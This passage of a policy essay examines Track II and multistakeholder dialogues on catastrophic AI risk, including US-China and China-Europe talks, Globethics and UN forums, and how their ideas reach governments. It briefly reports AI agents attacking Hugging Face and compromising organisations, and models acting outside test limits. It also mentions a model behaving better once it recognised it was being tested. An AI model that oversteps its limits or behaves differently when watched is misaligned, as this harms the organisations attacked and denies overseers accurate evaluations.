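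David Edelman says the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than trust between the governments. Meserole describes a high-trust environment among the participants, who had got to know one another over dinners before the pandemic moved their meetings online. Mutual interest is a fairly low bar, since both sides may want to prevent an accidental war but may also attend to find out what the other is planning. Seven years of meetings show that both sides find them worth attending, but not that the meetings have made progress.

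### China and Europe

CISS runs a similar series with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, the mediation organisation in Geneva. Chinese and European experts met four times between 2024 and February 2025 to discuss how military AI might cause unintended escalation and how to prevent it. The organisers' account, Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), is dated April 2026, more than a year after the fourth meeting.

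In one scenario, an AI system that advises a navy misidentifies a civilian ship. Participants discussed flaws in the training data and the difficulties of automated decisions. They also noted that the agencies and countries involved would have no standard way to communicate after such an incident. In another scenario, an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm in a war zone. Participants considered how to divide responsibility among the system, its operators and those overseeing its decisions. According to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the Third Round of China-EU Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), experts from both sides at the Seoul meeting in September 2024 thought that AI might change how armies fight but not the basic principles of the laws of war.

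According to the summary, the participants consistently agreed that the risks were urgent and that dialogue should continue, which is to be expected of people who keep attending such meetings. A more useful conclusion is that militaries should slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to judge them. The organisers acknowledge that Chinese and European experts had different priorities and perspectives on some issues, but they don't say which.

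They also mention proposals for confidence-building measures, steps that make each side less likely to misread the other. Those in the summary are quite general, such as dealing with core technical risks first and sharing more information about incidents. Kahl's proposals for the United States and China are much more specific, perhaps because Kahl could make them without anyone else's agreement.

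The fourth China-Europe round took place in Munich on 12 February 2025, the day before CISS's twelfth round with Brookings began there. Tsinghua CISS's *Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) and the record of the American round show that Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, spoke at both. CISS can compare what Europeans and Americans say on consecutive days, while the two Western groups would have to arrange to share notes. CISS scheduled the meetings the same way in February 2026, when the fifth China-Europe round turned to the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the 5th Round of "China-Europe Dialogue on AI* (2026).

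### The digital economy dialogue

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations founded its Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy in 2019 and has run it with the China-U.S. Green Fund since 2022. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, leads the American side, and Xu Lin, who used to work at China's main economic planning agency, leads the Chinese side. The two sides end each dialogue by drafting a consensus agreement, which the organisers share with agencies in both governments.

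The dialogue covers semiconductors and wireless networks as well as AI, but the October 2025 agreement contains several recommendations on catastrophic risk. The delegations wanted the two countries to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and to promote red lines for AI safety at the United Nations. They also called for official talks on methods of testing models. They thought making the two countries' methods compatible was more realistic in the near term than adopting uniform standards.

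The boldest recommendation was for leading AI labs and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, "not subject to bilateral pressures". The labs probably could not escape those pressures, since both governments regulate them and decide which foreign visitors get visas.

The two delegations signed the same text despite their disagreements. It attributes some views to only one side. For example, only the Chinese participants describe China's export controls on rare earths as a response to American restrictions on chips, so the Americans did not have to endorse that description. Both delegations expected American restrictions on advanced AI chips to continue, probably with some changes, without saying whether they should continue, so supporters and opponents of the restrictions could both accept the forecast. The delegations also used the word "safety" differently, and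 they recorded the difference and recommended more work on common ground.

A hurried reader could easily mistake all this for broader agreement. The cover date is also slightly misleading. The text mentions a TikTok deal that came after the dialogue, so someone was still editing it then.

### The meeting in Thailand

American and Chinese experts on AI and defence met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. Retired general Jack Shanahan and an anonymous former senior US official described their plans to DefenseScoop beforehand. They asked it to publish nothing until the meeting was over, to "protect the process".

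The group had already used role-play to get beyond general principles. In one exercise, an imaginary country's weapon kills a pilot from another country, and the government responsible says the algorithm made a mistake. The participants realised that nobody would believe this, because a government that had killed the pilot on purpose would offer the same excuse. The explanation could be credible only if the country had already done a lot of work on safety standards and been open about its technology. The former official thought this was an "eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss principles.

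Some exchanges were tense. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a man the former official described as a Chinese official proposed a 75% safety level. The Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable, and he asked in reply what it would cost: "One dead American?" The former official was unsure whether he was joking.

The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind, because the Americans wanted to pass on information and an intelligence report might be the fastest way to do so.

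In Thailand, the Americans hoped to finalise standards for testing military AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarises 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed that December. These practices are probably the result of the work in Thailand, since the subject and timing fit closely. The experts wanted militaries to test AI under conditions as close as possible to real operations, keep testing it after deployment, and identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command systems.

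The former official had described a more demanding idea, in which a country would investigate the cause of a serious accident and keep the system out of use until it had fixed the fault. In the finished document, the experts recommend only that governments and international agencies "consider establishing standards" for investigation and remediation. They may have weakened the idea to reach agreement, or thought governments should work out the details.

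The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's earlier *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* may also belong to this series. It is a draft from a two-year consultation among a similar mix of Chinese, American and other experts. Shanahan recalls that when he joined, around 2020, participants were working on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

### What outsiders can check

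| Output | Example | What outsiders can check | Effect on candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated consensus text | Digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | Exact wording, delegates' names, changes from year to year | Delegates may speak freely in the room but bargain over the text |
| Organisers' summary | China-Europe dialogue, April 2026 | Topics, scenarios and broad conclusions, but not who held which view | Participants need not defend the wording, and organisers can leave out disputes |
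| No public product | Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, first few years | Almost nothing except what participants later choose to tell | Participants have the most freedom, though their governments may still hear what they said |

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes the participants in its dialogue as evenly divided between the two countries, but the 2025 consensus agreement names eight Americans and 16 Chinese. None of the 24 is listed as working for a developer of frontier models, which may have made it easier to recommend that the labs hold their own dialogue.

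The drawback is that many people have to accept each sentence. If each of the 24 delegates independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a given sentence, it would survive only about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴), compared with 95% if only one delegate had to approve it. In practice the delegation leaders probably settle many of these questions, but blunt sentences will still tend to be cut.

An organisers' summary is harder to check, but sometimes two organisers publish separate accounts of the same dialogue, which can be compared. Tsinghua CISS wrote in its 2024 interim report that 25 AI terms had achieved "joint interpretation". Brookings wrote the same month that the teams had not tried to reach shared definitions. CISS may have meant only that both teams had interpreted the same 25 terms, but a reader who saw just one account would probably misjudge how much the teams agreed.

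With no published output, outsiders depend on anecdotes. A consensus text or summary would almost certainly have omitted the remark about the dead American, though the remark reveals more about the mood in the room than most official wording. But it was reported by one anonymous American, and the Chinese speaker has had no chance to explain it.

Organisers can also start publishing later, as Brookings and Tsinghua did after several years. This order seems sensible because participants can get to know one another before they have to worry about an audience. Alternatively, the host organisations can publish a text under their own names. After a biosecurity dialogue in Beijing in November 2025, NTI and a Chinese arms control association issued a joint statement on shared priorities, so individual participants did not have to defend it.

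Signed essays are a good alternative when the two sides disagree. Sisson's readers can see who holds which view, and no author has to accept anyone else's wording. But the authors know both governments can read what they publish. Xiao's reply stays close to Beijing's public complaints about American technology policy, and readers cannot tell whether Xiao was more critical of China's policies in private.

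## Open roundtables with many kinds of participants

An agreement between American and Chinese experts would leave out most of the world's people, though an AI catastrophe could affect them too. Some organizers therefore bring together ethicists, teachers, companies, civil society groups and diplomats from many countries. They want wide participation rather than a bargain between two rivals, partly because they doubt that a small group of specialists knows which harms matter most to other people.

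### The Globethics roundtables

Globethics' series "Track II: Diplomacy for Global AI Safety" began with a dinner in Geneva in July 2025, alongside a UN-backed AI summit. The co-hosts were a Tsinghua University institute and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scientific society that Stuart Russell directs. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Roundtable*, the organisers wanted to build trust among people from different fields who felt responsible for confronting catastrophic risks, to understand those risks better, and to find ways to monitor and prevent them.

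Three more roundtables took place at the Global Ethics Forum 2025, also in Geneva.

| Roundtable | Question | Participants | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action for AI safety | Which real risks does AI pose, and how can different groups reduce them together? | Experts from several sectors | Speakers described cases from their own work, then the group mapped risks and responses |
| From augmented technology to knowledge decay | How can AI strengthen human thinking rather than erode it? | A working group of experts | The group discussed risks to knowledge and possible safeguards |
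| Dinner | What do diplomats and experts need from each other to monitor and reduce catastrophic risks? | Delegates from 12 diplomatic missions, with civil society, academia, industry and AI researchers | Open exchange |

Globethics gives no headcount for any of them. It names six of the 12 missions: South Africa, Bangladesh, the European Union, Jordan, Panama and China. It quotes speakers by role, such as "Former Minister", so readers cannot tell how many people shared a view.

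The participants declined to rank the risks, and one said it was "almost impossible" to call any of them more important than the others. Many of their examples were harms that had already happened. In the Netherlands, a tax authority's algorithm tended to flag parents with dual nationality as high-risk, and some families lost their children to foster care. Other participants worried that students accept a model's answers without question, and that language models "correct" Arabic dialects into the standard form. They concluded that education should be the area of greatest concern.

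Participants were less receptive to warnings of catastrophe in the usual sense. When a policy advocate raised Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about deceptive AI and superintelligence, Globethics reports "major pushback" from the other experts. Some thought talk of superintelligence distracts from surveillance and from weapons already killing people in Gaza and Ukraine. One said that AI is "just probability". That is a weak argument about danger, since a system that predicts text by probability can still help someone break into a power grid. The suspicion that companies might use fears of distant risks to escape responsibility for present harm is more reasonable.

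Participants discussed in some detail how AI agents working together could cause a catastrophe. An error by one agent can spread to the rest, and each agent may act on a different picture of the world. Several people wanted developers to build in a "stop button" for agents that behave unexpectedly.

The third dialogue in the series was a panel at a Melbourne conference in November 2025. Globethics' *Global experts map path forward for AI safety in Melbourne* (2025) lists four speakers, including a Microsoft director and a Tsinghua professor.

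### Who should do what

Globethics published the results of the three forum roundtables in January 2026 as a list of 12 recommendations, without separating them by roundtable. Some are easy to match by subject, such as the call to teach critical thinking, which fits the session on knowledge decay. But readers can't tell from the list which recommendations the diplomats at the dinner supported.

Only one of the 12 clearly states both who should act and what they should do. The table shows it alongside five less complete ones.

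| Recommendation | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Companies | Identify their systems' possible existential risks and specify how people will oversee them |
| Due diligence | Not named, presumably buyers | Ask about a product's effects and remedies before adopting it |
| Reporting | Not named | Set up a shared mechanism, "some kind of radar system", for future risks |
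| Education | Not named | Give critical thinking and ethics as much weight as coding |
| Public-private dialogue | Governments, civil society and industry | Cooperate more closely |
| Digital sovereignty | Not named | Promote it |

Even the recommendation on assessment leaves out who would require or check the assessments. It also stretches "existential" to cover knowledge decay and the cultural erosion of linguistic minorities. A company could carefully assess its model's effect on minority languages without ever testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

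During the discussions, an ambassador asked for a binding treaty on certain aspects of autonomous weapons by 2026. This proposal had a deadline and an obvious set of actors, but it is not among the 12 recommendations. One participant complained of "too many initiatives and principles, not a lot of actual measures", which also applies fairly well to the recommendations.

### AI Safety Connect

AI Safety Connect also brings in many kinds of participants, but it focuses more closely on advanced AI. Its co-founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, came to New Delhi in February 2026, during that year's international AI summit. Hodes told participants that "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of these summits and that the aim was to put it back, according to Lokmat Times. Brookings (2026) found that the main summit signalled a shift in the global agenda from safety to the spread and adoption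 of AI.

About 250 people came for a day of nine panels, workshops and demonstrations on 18 February. Two days later, at the summit itself, a one-hour session put ministers and heads of international organisations on stage. Nine people spoke, which left each of them less than seven minutes on average. Digital Watch records several quite specific proposals:

- Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, wanted a common system for reporting AI incidents, which might grow into an international response centre.
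- Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, planned to update the country's list of research priorities for AI safety and improve testing tools within a year. Teo compared this to aviation, where regulators set the distance between aircraft only after long research and simulation.
- Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, wanted Southeast Asian countries to create agencies that could enforce standards, which otherwise exist only on paper.
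- Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic and DeepMind, called for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence, and doubted that investors could still influence the leading companies.

Most of these speakers described work their own organisations could do, so readers can check whether they did it. Singapore has since published its 2026 research priorities, but Teo was reporting existing plans that Singapore would probably have carried out without the session. Tallinn's proposal is the most directly aimed at catastrophe, but nobody on the stage had the power to carry it out.

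The speakers also disagreed about what matters most. Cormann rejected any single solution and wanted progress in every area, while Tallinn thought the race itself was the main danger. The hour-long session left them little time to work through this disagreement.

AI Safety Connect's meeting at the UN in September 2026 dealt more directly with loss of control. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a Manila Times report, Yoshua Bengio said serious danger requires an AI system with a misaligned goal, enough ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act. Security measures address only the surroundings, and Bengio expected sufficiently capable systems to get through them. Participants called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to El Cronista's *UN*. About 300 people from many professions were invited, and the meeting was closed to the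 public.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

Globethics and AI Safety Connect can invite whomever they like, whereas every member state has a seat at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created this official process, which was first held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The UN counts over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that one of the two co-chairs gave higher figures, more than 4,000 participants and 170 countries.

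Companies, academics and civil society could send written comments beforehand, and the organisers received 1,532 submissions from organisations and individuals. At the meeting, a government and a non-government representative jointly chaired each of the four thematic discussions, one of which was on safe and trustworthy AI. The Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, and it ended with a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They listed four areas of emerging agreement, none specifically about catastrophic risk: AI's promise, unequal access, human rights and international cooperation.

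A meeting this large cannot go far into any subject. Three minutes for each of the 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcome the attention to poorer countries, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they find that the discussions seldom identified the companies and governments responsible for particular harms, and that the UN has no authority to turn the talk into enforceable commitments. They overstate the case when they describe the United States as absent. A White House adviser spoke there, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, though American participation was only at working level.

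The UN also kept military AI off the agenda, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Participants at the Globethics roundtables could discuss autonomous weapons and nuclear command, and one complained that official institutions treat military subjects as "taboo".

### Are these events Track II?

The Globethics roundtables partly fit the usual idea of Track II, since a private organisation ran them and at least some of the discussion covered subjects that official meetings avoid. But the dinner was Track 1.5 at most, because the 12 missions took part. The roundtables also lacked the opposing sides in Peter Jones's definition, since participants such as a teacher from India and a diplomat from Panama did not represent two sides of a dispute. "Multistakeholder dialogue" is a more accurate name for them. The Melbourne panel was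 a conference session.

The Track II label affects what people expect. A government that hears of a Track II dialogue with China may assume that the participants have tested an idea against Chinese objections. At the Globethics dinner, a Chinese delegate was one of many participants, and the published recommendations do not record what that delegate thought of any of them.

AI Safety Connect's public panels are not Track II either, since ministers speak on the record for their governments. Its closed workshops come much closer. Its *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025) invited at most ten technical people from frontier companies and independent groups to a two-hour meeting in New York. They would speak for themselves, under the Chatham House Rule, about how rival companies, rather than rival states, could coordinate on safety and how to verify red lines.

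AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop* describes a longer workshop in Singapore that aimed to bring together experts from Eastern and Western AI companies to discuss how to communicate with one another and to stress-test safety thresholds. A Singaporean government agency co-hosted it, and a Beijing safety institute contributed expertise. This makes the workshop Track 1.5, and closer to the US-Chinese dialogues than anything in the Globethics series.

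### What breadth adds and costs

People from outside the field can notice things that specialists miss. A former minister at the Geneva roundtables had watched colleagues draft policy from AI outputs without questioning them. One minister had asked for licences to upload all the country's financial data into a chatbot, to avoid reading full reports. Another participant connected this habit with nuclear weapons, where human control offers less protection if the human tends to accept what the AI recommends. Sun Chenghao made much the same point in the Brookings exchange, but the former minister had seen the habit firsthand in government.

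Wide participation can also make a rule easier to enforce. The scientists who met in London wanted companies that make DNA to screen their orders. A terrorist could order DNA in a country that does not require screening, so the rule would need support from many governments outside the US-Chinese talks. Those governments are more likely to support it if they helped define the problem.

The Globethics series shows how open roundtables can lose focus. The aims of the July dinner all concerned catastrophic risk. Globethics proposed in its recommendations from the forum later that year to "move beyond the preliminary focus on preventing catastrophic harm" and promote human flourishing. Only two of the 12 recommendations mention existential risks.

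A small survey suggests why this may happen when a broad group sets its own agenda. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student project at Geneva's Graduate Institute in partnership with Globethics, surveyed 17 people, including diplomats, technical experts and academics. Respondents rated military use the most severe of seven risks and loss of control the least severe, though 59% still rated the severity of loss of control high or very high. One changed answer would move that figure by about six points.

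Tanner and colleagues report that, in comments sent to the UN, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Groups outside government may therefore care more about safety than their own governments do, or they may have meant something different by "safety", such as protecting children from chatbots.

A convenor can invite many kinds of people and still limit the subject. On the opening day of the UN Dialogue, the Red Cross federation and other groups hosted the launch of a report solely about extreme AI risks, and the heads of major humanitarian and civil society organisations promised to support its recommendations, according to ICT4Peace. The July dinner also had a mixed guest list and a narrow subject. The forum probably lost focus more because of its agenda than because of the number of professions represented.

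The link to decision-makers is harder to fix. Open events attract officials, and a minister from Singapore can act on a good idea at once, but the most capable models come mainly from American and Chinese companies. No American official spoke at AI Safety Connect's UN meeting in September 2025, according to Axios (2025), and that week the White House's science adviser rejected any centralised international control of AI.

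Companies attend more readily, but other participants distrust them. In Ebner and colleagues' survey, respondents rated companies an average of 2.54 out of 5 for qualities such as trustworthiness and willingness to share safety information, and academics 3.67. Few respondents came from companies, which may have lowered their score. Ebner and colleagues want companies to send people who develop the models rather than policy staff. The developers would probably say more in a closed workshop of ten than on a stage in front of 250 people.

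## How ideas reach official talks

Participants in a US-Chinese Track II dialogue usually have to get their ideas into talks between the two governments, whereas a minister at an open roundtable can act on a good idea without asking anyone. The two governments have met only a few times to discuss AI, so each official decision can be compared with what the unofficial groups had discussed beforehand.

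### From Woodside to Shenzhen

In November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames this mismatch for the talks' drift into politics and trade. Accounts of the meeting's subject seem to differ. The same paper describes it as focused on military uses of AI, whereas *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks.

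Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not say how either country would check that the other was doing so. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for almost two years.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought it could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, but it took four months. On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles economic policy, in New York for trade consultations. China's commerce ministry said these included the two countries' first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent also proposed that the countries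 warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. Beijing had not said whether it accepted as of the next day, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

Accounts of the presidents' summit in Washington later that week conflict mainly because they were written at different times. Kelly and colleagues, who found no formal agreement on AI, last updated their article on the afternoon of 25 September. Less than six hours later, the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the fact sheet announced an AI dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and an agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI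 incidents* noted that Beijing did not comment immediately, but on 26 September the state news agency Xinhua announced the same two results in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

By the end of the summit, the incident channel had therefore gone from an American proposal to an agreement. Kelly and colleagues are still right in a narrow sense, because the governments announced it in separate statements and had only promised to set it up. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua kept "artificial intelligence".

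On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, but a week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the second phrase would exclude smaller actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader account from Xinhua, in which Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", without mentioning the military.

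| Outcome | American account | Chinese account | Not yet public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | How anyone would check |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Who answers, which incidents count, what follows an alert |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI must remain under human control | Which operations count, how anyone would check |

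The governments planned another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again under the trade consultations, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the round was still upcoming. Neither government seems to have published a result by 5 December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

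### Shanahan and the nuclear statement

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who takes part in talks on military AI, told NPR that Biden and Xi's nuclear statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". The timing fits his account, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on the principle by April 2024, seven months before the two leaders affirmed it.

But officials took more than a year to negotiate the statement, according to Mint, so they must have started by about November 2023, before the Brookings and Tsinghua teams made their agreement public. The teams may well have discussed the principle earlier, but their meetings were private, so outsiders cannot tell who had the idea first.

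The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons, so the United States did not need the idea in 2024. The dialogues could still have helped persuade China to say something similar in public, or shown American officials that China might agree.

MacCarthy and Schonander think neither government needed to be persuaded to make the statement. In their view, each already thought the restraint sensible for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. Concordia AI offers a third account, crediting the official talks in Geneva, which Singer considers a failure.

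Shanahan has spent years in these dialogues, so he has some reason to believe they were worthwhile. He retired before the official negotiations began and probably knows the unofficial side much better. He may be right, but a negotiator from either government would be a better witness.

Shanahan's word "only" is also hard to defend. Suppose, for illustration, that the statement had a 60% chance of happening without the dialogues and an 80% chance with them. If the dialogues could only have helped, there would be a one in four chance (20 of the 80 percentage points) that the statement would not have happened without them. For Shanahan's claim to be true, the chance without the dialogues would have to be zero. That seems much too low for a principle that required neither government to give up anything it was known to want. The dialogues may have made the statement easier to reach, but the public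 evidence does not show by how much.

### Beran and the military talks

Sarah Beran, then a White House official, makes a more modest claim. She says officials used Track II meetings to float ideas for restoring military talks before negotiating formally. She was in a better position to know because she could see both stages, while Shanahan probably saw only the first.

The public record confirms that China suspended the talks in August 2022 and that Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to resume them. The account of what happened in between depends on Beran's word. She does not name the dialogue, say who raised which idea or describe how the Chinese participants responded. When she spoke to NPR, she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which benefits when people think Track II dialogues work.

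Other things had changed by the time of the Woodside summit. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, had been under American sanctions since before he took the job, and Beijing gave the sanctions as a reason for refusing a meeting between him and his American counterpart. Xi's government removed Li in October 2023, three weeks before the summit. Both presidents also wanted something to announce there, and renewed military contact was an obvious choice.

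One of the suspended series, on safety at sea, dates from a 1998 agreement, so its format didn't need to come from a Track II meeting either. That series met in Shanghai in November 2026, and a separate group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the presidents had also agreed in September to speed up the work on crisis communication. The contacts have clearly lasted, but this is little evidence of where the ideas for restoring them came from.

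Beran's account is quite believable as a description of how the two governments explored terms, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have failed to agree without the dialogue. The ideas seem to have started with American officials, who used the dialogue to find out how the Chinese side might react, whereas in the usual picture outsiders develop an idea and take it to officials. Organisers who want to be useful in this way need the trust of both governments more than they need original proposals.

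### The incident channel

The agreement to set up an incident channel is recent enough to examine while people still remember how it came about. In May 2026, two days before the presidents met in Beijing, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed incident reporting and early warning the same week, according to Concordia AI. Alvin Wang Graylin heard a similar proposal at the World AI Conference in July, and the American government made its own proposal in September.

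This order of events is consistent with experts having influenced officials, and Xiao has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue for years. But officials had also been reading the news. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the limits of their tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). A treasury secretary worried about attacks on banks could easily have thought of a warning system without the experts' help.

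Crisis lines between governments are also an old idea, so the general concept of an AI hotline is too obvious to trace to any one meeting. Such lines have not always worked. The Straits Times reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The details of the channel could reveal more about Track II influence. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wants designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the governments start by sharing limited information, some of it already public, and gradually add to it, according to China Daily. If the channel used unusual incident categories that a Track II group had written down first, the group would have a good claim to have influenced it. The governments have not published these details yet, so dialogue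 organisers still have time to record what they proposed and to whom.

Similar wording alone can mislead readers about where an idea came from. In May 2026 Bessent spoke of "best practices for AI." In July MacCarthy and Schonander began a Brookings article by quoting him, and recommended that the governments exchange best practices for assessing AI models before release. In November Bessent said he expected to do almost exactly that. The phrase had gone from Bessent to the experts, and perhaps back to him.

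After Geneva, many experts wanted technical specialists at the talks and a clear separation between AI safety and trade. The governments kept chip export controls out of the September talks, as these experts had advised, but put the AI dialogue under their trade consultations, with two economic officials in charge. The experts' advice may have affected the decision on export controls, but both governments also had reason to avoid a dispute over chips that could spoil their summit.

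### The routes between the two settings

The simplest route is for participants to brief officials. The Americans who went to Thailand in 2024 met Pentagon officials before they left and arranged to meet them again afterwards. At a briefing, an official can ask questions and find out how strongly the other side objected, which published summaries often leave out. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in talks on economics and AI, says participants bring back a "road map" of how the other side might react. An official may drop a bad proposal because of this information, in which case the dialogue has influenced policy without a visible result.

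Some groups send officials a text. The National Committee shares its consensus agreements with agencies in both governments, so officials in Washington and Beijing can read the same words instead of relying on what each delegation remembers. Its October 2025 agreement recommended official talks on how to test models. Thirteen months later, Bessent told a meeting of the committee that he expected to exchange ways of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

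This is one of the closer matches between a Track II recommendation and an official plan, but it is weaker evidence of influence because many other people recommended the same thing. Siddiqui and colleagues had proposed talks on testing in 2025, and Singer proposed them the day before the Beijing summit. Bessent's choice of audience shows that the committee can get a senior official's attention. It also gave him a chance to tell people who run unofficial dialogues what the government wanted to discuss.

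A participant who joins a government can bring ideas from the dialogue without having to persuade officials to accept a document. Jerome Wiesner did this when he became Kennedy's science adviser. Recent American examples are mostly of people moving from government to Track II. Beran and Colin Kahl did so after working in the Biden administration, and could then explain how officials think but no longer made the decisions. They may return to government under another president, so a dialogue's influence could appear years after the meeting. By then it would be very hard to separate what they learned there from what they learned elsewhere.

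A list of someone's former jobs is poor evidence that they carried ideas between them. Chhabra, for example, worked at Brookings before he joined the White House and led the American team in Geneva, and he later went to Anthropic. He could have carried ideas between all three, but to show that he did, a historian would need to know which ideas he carried and when.

Other people work in both settings. Xue Lan advises China's cabinet and speaks at the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, so he can raise a point from the dialogue when he advises the cabinet, without any formal handover. Chinese scholars can also publish their proposals just before a summit, as Xiao did. Concordia AI cautions that such articles are not official policy, though it thinks they help shape the debate in China. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an idea started in the dialogue, because the same adviser may have brought it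 there from the government.

### Changing a company's practice

A company can add a safety test or delay a release without a treaty or any other government action. For example, an engineer who runs tests at an American company might hear a Chinese researcher explain how a model behaved better once it recognised that it was being tested. Within weeks, the engineer could check the company's next model for the same behaviour, possibly without either government knowing.

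Chinese and American developers seem to have reached similar views. Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. People from both organisations signed the scientists' statement in Venice in 2024, so they had at least some contact. But both also publish research and read the same papers, and similar results may mean only that the models have similar weaknesses.

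Contact through dialogues has not persuaded companies to share their most sensitive systems. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. It let selected organisations use the model to repair their systems, eventually including 150 organisations, none of them Chinese, in 15 countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. An Anthropic employee had chaired a session of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue a year earlier. In June the US government restricted foreign access to the model, so Anthropic could no longer have granted the request.

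A dialogue is therefore more likely to change what a company does with its own models than what it gives to a rival country. Even then, it competes with other influences. Company leaders can talk to politicians directly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were due at the state dinner for Xi in September. Regulators, customers and embarrassing accidents can also make a company add a test.

Researchers could allow for some of this by comparing companies over time. Suppose ten companies send staff to a dialogue and ten similar ones do not. Beforehand, four of the participating companies and two of the others test whether their models can copy themselves. A year later, eight and five do. The participating companies started two ahead, because companies that worry about safety are more likely to attend, and are now three ahead. The dialogue might explain the increase of one, but with groups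 this small it could easily be chance. Few companies say exactly when they introduced a test or why.

### Evidence that would settle the question

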